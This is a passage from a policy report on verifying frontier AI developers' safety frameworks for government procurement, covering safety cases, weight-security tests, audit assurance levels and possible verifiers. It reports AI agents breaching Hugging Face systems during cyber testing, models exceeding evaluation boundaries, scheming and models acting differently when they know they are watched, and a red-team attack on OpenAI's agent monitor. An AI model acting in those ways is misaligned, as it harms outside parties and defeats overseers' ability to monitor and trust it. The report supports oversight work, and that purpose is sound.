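Signatories of the Code already have to write something similar. For each model, they must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Nicolai (2024), in *Safety Cases for Procurement of AI*, proposed using safety cases in government purchasing. She argued that they could update procurement for the risks of AI without changing the existing purchasing frameworks in the US and Britain. Suppliers would have to answer a question that few purchasing forms include, "How do you know that your system is safe enough?" The proposal won a prize on an AI governance course, but participants had only four weeks for their projects, so it is better read as an argument for trying the method than as evidence that it works.

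Nicolai was thinking of AI in public services, such as childcare benefits and unemployment support, where a bad decision can change someone's life. Her method fits those uses well but is less suited to severe risks. The stated use of the California department's assistant, for example, would be drafting letters and summarizing case files. A convincing case might show that staff read every letter before it goes out and that case files stay on secure servers. The same model, sold to another customer, could still help that customer build a weapon.

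To address severe risks, the safety case would have to cover the model as the developer offers it to everyone. The developer would have to write it, and agencies could share it, with a shorter supplement for each use.

Judging the argument is harder. The developer chooses the evidence and will choose what helps it. A purchasing office could not be expected to spot the kind of weakness that METR, a specialist, found in Anthropic's February report. Safety cases therefore make an agency more dependent on its verifier. They also make it easier for a rejected bidder to complain that another verifier would have accepted its case.

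The verifier could fix some of this by requiring the developer to list the evidence against each claim as well as for it, and any condition that would defeat the argument could trigger a new check. Even so, prescriptive rules look better wherever experts broadly agree on what works, as they do for much of computer security. Safety cases make most sense for dangerous capabilities, where experts accept no pass mark.

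### Turning "strong protection" into a test

If a developer's framework promises "strong protection for model weights", a verifier can't test that promise until someone specifies which weights it covers and who might steal them. Here we take the promise to mean protecting every copy of the weights of any model supplied under the contract against theft by organized criminals and the company's own employees, but not by the best-resourced states.

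The Code lets each company decide which attackers it defends against. For a purchasing rule, the agency should probably decide. Anthropic was free to narrow its own security standard in 2025, but it could not have narrowed a list of attackers set by the agency.

The requirements in the first three rows below come from the Code's security appendix, and the break-in test builds on its call for frequent red teaming. The deadlines and test conditions are illustrative.

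| Requirement | Evidence | Pass | Partial failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure register lists every device and location that stores the weights | The register, and the verifier's own scan of storage systems | The scan finds no unlisted copy | Unlisted copy on an encrypted company server: correct and rescan within 10 business days |
| Only authorized people and software can reach the weights, and the company rechecks the list every six months | Access list, a year of logs and the last two rechecks | Every log entry matches the list, and both rechecks were on time | Late recheck but no unauthorized access: complete it within 30 days |
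| Copying weights to an unmanaged device triggers an alert | Five attempts to copy a dummy file that has the same protection as the weights | Staff respond to all five alerts within an hour | All five alerts work but a response is late: retest within 30 days |
| The named attackers cannot take the weights | A four-week break-in test by two outside teams, one of which starts with an employee's account | Neither team could have taken the weights | A team gets past some defences but could not reach the weights: close the route and retest within 60 days |

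Any result worse than those in the last column is a full failure. If the scan finds a copy on an employee's personal laptop, for example, or the dummy file leaves the building without triggering an alert, the developer gets no certificate until it has fixed the problem and the verifier has checked again. After a partial failure, the developer could get a conditional certificate that names the problem and expires on the deadline. Attackers can combine small gaps, so an agency might reasonably treat three partial failures as a full one.

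The agency should not average the results. If each row were worth 25 points, a developer could score 75 out of 100 even though a team hired to try to steal the model's weights had found a way to do it.

A pass would mean that the controls worked on the dates of the check and that two competent teams failed to get past them in four weeks. A better-funded team might succeed, so the certificate should name the attackers to keep anyone from mistaking it for protection against a hostile state. An agency that wanted such protection could require a higher level on RAND's security scale and a much harder break-in test. An agency could also drop the criterion for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody would need to steal them. The Code goes a little further and exempts any model less capable than one with public weights.

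The same process could work for a promise of "robust" filters, with attacks on the filters replacing the break-in test. For now, it could not work for a promise to stop before a model becomes too dangerous, because nobody knows what should count as a pass.

### Who should write it, and whether to wait

Developers know the most about their models and have an obvious interest in a lenient standard. A consensus process such as the INCITS one reduces the influence of that interest but does not remove it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large developers, has endorsed the project, and its director, Chris Meserole, expects the standard to keep pace with the technology. Companies can also afford to send people to far more drafting meetings than most civil society groups can.

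The pool of independent experts is small. James Gealy edits the ISO/IEC draft on benchmarks and red teaming, co-edits a European standard on AI risk management, and leads early international work on AI safety, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. He also works at SaferAI, the group behind the 65 criteria.

CAISSI would be the natural government body to write a standard in the US, but it is poorly placed to do so. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Political direction can also change a standard's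 content. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI framework. None of these is central to severe risk, but a later administration could intervene on a topic that is.

NIST is trying to speed up the drafting of standards. In a pilot called Zero Drafts, it collects comments, writes a thorough draft and then hands the text to a standards body (ANSI, 2026). The first draft, in July, covered public documentation for AI models and datasets. Something similar could work for safety frameworks. The standards body could settle the requirements and testing methods, but for purchasing, the government should set the pass mark because it decides how much risk to accept from its suppliers.

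Developers would revise their frameworks faster than even a quick process could update the standard. The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter spent nine months on it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they suggested regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic was revising its policy roughly once a month.

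The Code partly addresses this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods instead of naming them. This keeps the text current for longer, but the verifier has to decide what the state of the art is, and a developer that fails will dispute that decision. A purchasing standard could instead keep its objectives fixed and list the current tests in a dated annex. The government could revise the annex every few months, and verifiers would record on each certificate which edition they used. Developers would know in advance which tests they had to pass under the current edition.

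There is a reasonable argument for waiting. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes an OpenAI proposal for regulating advanced AI for specifying the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on. The institute argues that most of what would make that regime work "has yet to be built". A purchasing rule written now would run into the same gaps. It could lock an immature test into years of contracts, and officials who trusted the resulting certificate might check less carefully than they would without it. INCITS may also produce something better within a year or two.

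But much of the work doesn't depend on the missing science. A verifier can already compare test dates with a deadline, match access logs to a list of names and check whether an alert goes off. There is also no obvious point at which to stop waiting, because the models will have changed again by the time INCITS finishes. If NTIA's forecast is right, requirements would also speed the growth of the auditing industry, which is another reason not to wait.

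This reply is convincing for adherence and for the security of model weights, but much weaker for capability thresholds, where a certificate would imply more knowledge than anyone has. For those thresholds, an agency could require a safety case and a published opinion from the verifier, and wait to set a pass mark until experts can agree on one.

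## How would a verifier carry out the check, and how sure could it be?

A verifier could issue the same certificate after three weeks of reading what a developer chose to hand over or after a year of unannounced visits. An agency that asks only for "independent verification" will probably get the cheaper check, so it has to specify how thorough the check must be.

In January 2026 a group of researchers published a plan for such checks, which they call frontier AI auditing. They define this as a rigorous third-party check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. This definition covers adherence, and also adequacy where a usable standard exists. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. The plan sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit gives.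 It applies to developers whose general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best, and it mostly leaves out models whose weights anyone can download.

### From scope to follow-up

The table shows one workable order of events, based largely on the AAL plan.

| Step | Access the verifier needs | Protection for confidential material |
|---|---|---|
| Agree scope and criteria | The framework, an organization chart and a list of all models, including internal ones | Both sides sign a confidentiality agreement first |
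| Obtain access | Accounts, laptops and desk space at the developer | The developer monitors the laptops, and files stay on its premises |
| Test controls | Permission to attack filters, monitoring and weight storage | The verifier reports holes privately and allows time to close them |
| Sample records | A complete index of logs, approvals and test runs | The verifier takes away notes, not copies |
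| Interview staff | People from safety, security, policy and product teams, without their managers | The verifier does not name them |
| Rerun or observe evaluations | The exact model version, a version without filters, and computing power | A sealed test environment |
| Grade findings | The developer's comments on a draft | Only named people see the draft |
| Publish a summary | An agreed list of what the developer may redact | The board gets the full report, the public gets the conclusions |
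| Follow up | Corrected records and a chance to repeat failed tests | The original terms continue |

The contract's scope limits what the verifier can examine. If it covers only the model behind a chatbot, the verifier has no right to ask about a more capable model that staff use internally. The two sides should also write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees a result, so that neither can change the standard afterwards. The AAL researchers would let verifiers widen the scope if they find something important. Developers may resist an open-ended search of their files, so a fair compromise would let the verifier follow any lead that bears on the framework named in the contract.

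Verifiers often get too little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who propose a way to classify access, point to restricted use of the model, scarce information and short deadlines. With black-box access, a verifier can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With gray-box access, the verifier can also examine some of the model's internal workings, and with white-box access, all of them, including the weights. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what that means. An agency that borrowed the Code's text would have to define the term itself.

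Anthropic now sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. These exceptions would rarely hinder a check of a release decision. The exception for architecture could hinder a check of a claim about how fast AI research is accelerating, because better model designs are part of that progress.

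The check has to keep the developer's weights from leaking and the verifier's test questions hidden from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to answer them well. By January 2026, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried running tests inside a sealed part of a chip that hides each side's material from the other, but only on small models not in commercial use. Until this works on full-sized models, verifiers will mostly have to rely on supervised laptops, rooms at the developer's offices and legal penalties for leaks.

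A verifier tests a control by trying to defeat it. In October, METR reported on a three-week attack on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, found several new vulnerabilities that someone reading the system's documentation would probably have missed. METR's *Featured Research* lists a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

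Nobody can read every log, so the verifier has to sample. If 5% of the access records for model weights show a breach of the rules, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 0.5% do, a sample of that size will miss them all roughly three times out of four. Sampling is therefore a good way to find habitual carelessness, but it is likely to miss a single theft. The verifier also needs a complete list of logs to sample from, because even a very large sample can't reveal breaches in a log that the developer left off the list.

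Staff interviews can show how people make decisions in practice, but only if staff feel free to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a verifier should get the developer to tell staff in writing, before the first interview, what they may discuss.

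The verifier also needs to be able to report what company staff tell it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against rumour, but it also means that some published findings will rest on OpenAI's own attestation, when verification is supposed to provide better evidence than the company's word.

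To rerun a test for dangerous capabilities, the verifier needs the same version of the model that the developer tested, and often a version without filters, to see the worst it could do. Rerunning the test also carries risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. A verifier without a secure test environment would do better to watch the developer run the test, although it then depends on the developer's choice of test and settings, which can easily be out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, whereas developers now also sell models that work for hours with other software.

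Even a perfect rerun may reveal little about how the model behaves outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from one model to many interacting agents adds sources of variation. So a rerun is better evidence that the developer reported its results honestly than that the model is safe.

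The verifier should record how it knows each finding when it grades them. A verifier that copied a dummy file and saw the alert go off has better evidence than one that heard about the alerts from the head of security, but a careless report could list both as a pass. The developer should be able to correct factual errors in the draft, and the final version should show what changes it asked for. The AAL researchers say the verifier should count it against the developer if it refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

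The public summary should state the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and anything the verifier could not check. Developers' power over this text varies widely. For METR's Frontier Risk Report in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Under its newer arrangement with METR, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. The newer arrangement is better for a buyer because the company cannot withhold damaging evidence simply by declining to approve its release.

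Follow-up can be quick when the problem lies in a document. METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic, dated 11 February, on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and nine days later METR published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on the differences. The revised version was not yet public, so METR could say only that it expected the public version to be similar. Under a purchasing condition, the verifier should check once more to see what the developer actually published or fixed.

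### Four levels of assurance

The AAL researchers grade audits largely by how much the verifier takes on trust.

| Level | Time | Typical access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
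| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, broken promises in the areas it samples | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, extensive monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware |
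| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At AAL-1 the verifier accepts most of what the company tells it. The researchers acknowledge that such a check would not qualify as an audit in some other fields, but they consider it better than self-assessment alone. They count METR's October 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage among the first examples of such a check. METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers could not see.

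At AAL-2 the verifier relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, compares release decisions with the written policy, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers get. At AAL-3 it follows major decisions as they happen. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and the researchers think governments may one day need it to verify an agreement between the US and China.

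They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as companies that have had a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. In January they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

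AAL-1 looks too weak for a purchasing condition. The agency wants to know whether the developer follows its framework, and an AAL-1 audit can miss gaps between paperwork and practice. AAL-2 is the lowest level that checks adherence directly. About a million dollars per developer is also not much for an audit that many agencies can share.

Apollo's work at OpenAI comes close to AAL-2 in time and access. thezvi reports that six people will spend four months inside the company. They will have access to training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved at different points in training, and they can question researchers. But they will assess only four claims, all about whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,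 promised in September.

Much of the AAL plan is about the danger of checking one thing and drawing conclusions about another. A verifier may find the public chatbot safe while a version customized for one client has weaker filters. The company may change the settings after the test without changing the model. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, so a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them as part of a larger program. And a company can protect its public service well while leaving its model weights exposed. The researchers therefore want verifiers to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. A verifier who tested only the assistant sold to the California department could make all four mistakes.

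The researchers found that assessments at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Developers' documents often left out the methods, and sometimes even the evaluator's name. The assessments concentrated on what models could do and largely ignored how companies manage risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, defines third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models". Most assessments were done at a single point in time, and evaluators often had no chance to examine later updates. They worked under confidential contracts with no common terms and depended on the company's goodwill for access.

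METR's and Apollo's new arrangements fix some of this at two companies, but they do less to make assessments consistent between verifiers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that assessors often design their research differently, so two verifiers might well give the same developer different grades.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood, study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an unusually frank account of what they could and could not see. A verifier of a safety framework would face many of the same conditions, though this investigation covered a single incident.

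The two sides agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, mostly about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. A verifier checking whether a company had followed its framework would have had to start with the safeguards.

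OpenAI planned a two-day visit. The reviewers began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and how it reasoned. They asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used to communicate. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. The reviewers told OpenAI they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. The reviewers published on 26 August.

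The second visit showed why verifiers need to test whether their evidence is complete. The reviewers picked messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. The reviewers drew another 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93 of them, and believed they had identified the agent behind six more. From this and other evidence, they estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

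They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

The reviewers saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, but they could not rule out that the agents had altered or deleted records. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system that held the agents' earlier messages. They relied on OpenAI's attestation that the reviewers had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. A verifier working at AAL-2 or above would want to check such a statement against logs it chose itself.

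The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues had agents running on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They found several errors in the agents' work and expected that there were others. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. They thought they could not have done the job in the time available without AI help, which seems right. But a verifier that examines a developer's records with the developer's own model should at least repeat part of the work with another company's model.

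OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private report contained more than 100. In return, the reviewers could state at the top of the public report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not disclose, and they stated that it had not. Any verifier could include such a statement in its summary with almost no effort.

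The exercise is hard to place on the AAL scale. The raw records went deeper than AAL-1 requires, but the exercise lasted six days, less than any of the four levels calls for, and its scope excluded nearly everything about how OpenAI manages risk.

### How long a result stays true

A certificate describes a developer as it was on the dates of the check. METR published its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, so a buyer who relied on the review would have had outdated information about the company within a week.

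Developers also change products without renaming them. They can loosen a filter or connect a model to new tools without altering its weights, and either change can affect how much harm a user could do with it. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so even a recent result can understate the risk in ordinary use.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the check at fixed intervals. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports date from October 2025 and from March, May, October and November 2026, so one verifier can evidently check one company every few months. Periodic checks cost fairly little and give the verifier time to think. A yearly check may be enough for a company's governance, which changes slowly. But periodic checks can miss a problem that starts and ends between them. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers lasted eleven months, so it could have opened just after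 one yearly check and closed before the next. Automatically comparing the number of requests the filters screened with the number the model answered would probably have revealed the gap within days.

Continuous checking can also mean putting people inside the company. Anthropic compares METR's new role to bank supervision, where regulators permanently station examiners inside the largest banks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that evaluators in this position could follow a model's development and investigate the decisions behind its behaviour. An outsider who tests a model before release sees only the result. The disadvantages are cost and intrusion. Automatic monitors can break just as filters do, and somebody has to decide which alerts matter.

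The AAL researchers suggest combining the two, with yearly or half-yearly checks of governance and general security, an extra review after events such as a release or an incident, and automatic monitoring of settings and behaviour. A certificate would lapse or be downgraded when something important changed, but they concede that nobody has agreed on what counts as important. A developer that updates its model every week cannot have a new audit each time, yet fifty small updates can add up to a different model.

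Until there is agreement, a government buyer could require each certificate to name the model version, the framework version and the date of the check, and to expire after six months. The certificate would lapse earlier if the developer released a more capable model, revised its framework or had a serious incident, but the verifier could renew it after a short review of what had changed. Anthropic's policy allows at most six months between Risk Reports, so the verifier would normally have a new one to examine at each six-month check. Even this schedule would be too slow for the automated research threshold, where probably only a verifier already working inside the company could keep up.

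## Which bodies could do the verifying?

No existing body could check a developer's whole safety framework alone. Government institutes can test a model with its filters off but have little experience examining how a company makes decisions. Ordinary auditors can go through approvals and access logs, but few could judge a test of a model's biological-weapons risk.

| Body | Technical skill | Access | Independence | Legal powers | Capacity |
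|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Strong on cyber, biological and chemical risks | Unreleased models, often with safeguards removed | No money from developers, but they answer to a government that buys AI | None to demand entry | $10 million a year in the US, about $80 million in Britain |
| Specialist evaluators, mostly nonprofits | Strong on model behaviour and risk reports | The deepest so far, close to an employee's at one company | Few other business ties, but they need the developer's invitation | None | Teams of about six |
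| Commercial audit and security firms | Strong on security controls and records, uneven on frontier models | Whatever the contract allows | The developer usually pays and may buy other services | None beyond the contract | Large workforces, few frontier specialists |
| Accredited certification bodies | Strong on management systems | Documents, records and interviews | The developer pays, but an accreditor supervises | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate | Many auditors, but no severe-risk standard to apply |

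All four bodies are weakest in the legal powers column. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that developers can limit evaluators' access or do without them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A purchasing condition would be one such tool, because a developer that shut out the verifier would lose the sale.

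### Government institutes

The US institute, now called CAISSI, gets early access to models. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and it can test them in classified settings with experts from other agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements, so five companies were taking part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* calls these five the major frontier labs.

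CAISI also has a link to purchasing. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI began working with GSA in March on ways to evaluate AI systems. This work should help agencies compare products, but it doesn't include checking how developers behave.

CAISI is part of the federal government, so it would not qualify as a verifier for a federal purchase, but it could qualify for the California department's. This matters because the federal government has its own disputes with developers. In the spring, officials removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. The White House was reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. The Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were under way. If CAISI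 had failed Anthropic's framework that month, few people would have trusted the result.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a news report summarized in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reports that some people think the move could bring the institute more prominence and money, and it would benefit from both. But the institute has stopped publishing its research, so it would be a poor verifier for buyers who need to read the conclusions.

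Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded and also works by agreement with developers. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had attacked its safeguards against biological misuse and reported weaknesses, some of which OpenAI then fixed. A verifier testing filters would do similar work. The institute is also Anthropic's partner in the sealed-chip trials. No US agency controls it, which helps its independence, but Washington is unlikely to let a foreign government decide who may sell to the Pentagon.

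### What Executive Order 14409 adds

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section gives federal bodies two new instruments.

The order provides for a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. Several agencies jointly develop it and set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it and are therefore "covered frontier models". The order also provides for voluntary early access. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order says that its section on these measures does not authorize a mandatory licence or approval for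 new models.

The public knows little about how this works. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks, and notes that the order relies on existing funds.

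There is disagreement about how voluntary the arrangement is. *What Should Be Done*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, argues that the order created a licensing regime in practice. It cites the administration's withdrawal of public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, and says that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. So the government evidently has more power over releases than the order's text suggests, but that power doesn't give a buyer evidence that a developer follows its framework.

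The benchmark can't replace such evidence either. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. They wouldn't detect that a developer had skipped its own biological-weapons tests, left its model weights poorly protected or released a model without the approvals its framework requires. A high score doesn't show a breach, because the developer may have found the same hacking ability itself and added every safeguard it promised. The label "covered frontier model" describes what the model can do, so it doesn't show whether the company followed its framework.

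A broader set of tests would also have this problem if it covered only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the controls around the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs. Apollo says testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does embedded evaluations, but the incident supports it.

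Buyers also get nothing they could put in a contract file. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* (2026) describes the order as creating an expectation of openness "without a formal approval stamp". A purchasing office can ask whether the developer submitted its model, but it should not expect to learn what the benchmark contains, because the threshold is classified.

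### Two proposals for strengthening the order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These are research organizations with long-term ties to a federal agency, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42. The Federation names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as under FedRAMP.

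The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order doesn't say who qualifies for early access. NIST would first consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and would base the criteria on what a partner does. The criteria would make early access fairer, but they have little bearing on whether a developer keeps its promises.

The research centres are the more useful idea for purchasing. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but it doesn't address the centres' dependence on the agencies that sponsor them. A centre funded by the Defense Department could check the NSA's technical work, but it would not be independent of the department as a buyer. Unless someone widened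 its task, it would also be limited to checking a cyber benchmark.

The Federation of American Scientists has also suggested a new laboratory under the Commerce Department. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that such a laboratory could recruit from the same pools as industry, which ordinary government offices struggle to do. This would address CAISI's staff shortage more directly than the order does.

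### Specialist evaluators

METR has come closest to checking a framework. It has twice disputed Anthropic's reasoning in reviews of the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the aim of giving METR deep access is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Having originated the idea gives METR unusual expertise, but may also make it slower to conclude that frameworks as a whole don't work.

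METR is now working at OpenAI too. It will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This small nonprofit has a central role at two of the largest developers. That helps it compare them, but a purchasing rule that relied on the nonprofit would be hard to apply if METR lost its funding or fell out with either company.

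Apollo Research specializes more narrowly in whether models scheme against the people who control them. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training and showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. In its current pilot, Apollo will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. This work would help a verifier check a framework's claims about loss of control, but the verifier would need another organization to assess the security of model weights and biological risk.

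The other two groups at OpenAI show why an outside researcher isn't necessarily a verifier. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is a form of checking. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but a buyer should not count it as verification.

### Commercial firms and certification bodies

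Accenture is the clearest commercial example. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Accenture could supply many more staff than METR can. But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. As of early December, Accenture had no known published findings from the role, so its appointment is better evidence that a large firm is willing to do the job than that it can do it well.

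Commercial firms are the obvious choice for verifying security, since many already try to break into clients' systems and review who has access to them. TechTarget advises buyers to ask AI vendors for penetration-test summaries and SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accountant examines a company's controls. A firm that does such testing and review well could check most of the criteria for securing model weights without knowing much about AI.

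Accredited certification bodies have also assessed frontier developers. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that one of them, Schellman, had certified its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate was presumably in force during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. A company can meet that standard and still miss a broken filter, so this is not a criticism of Schellman.

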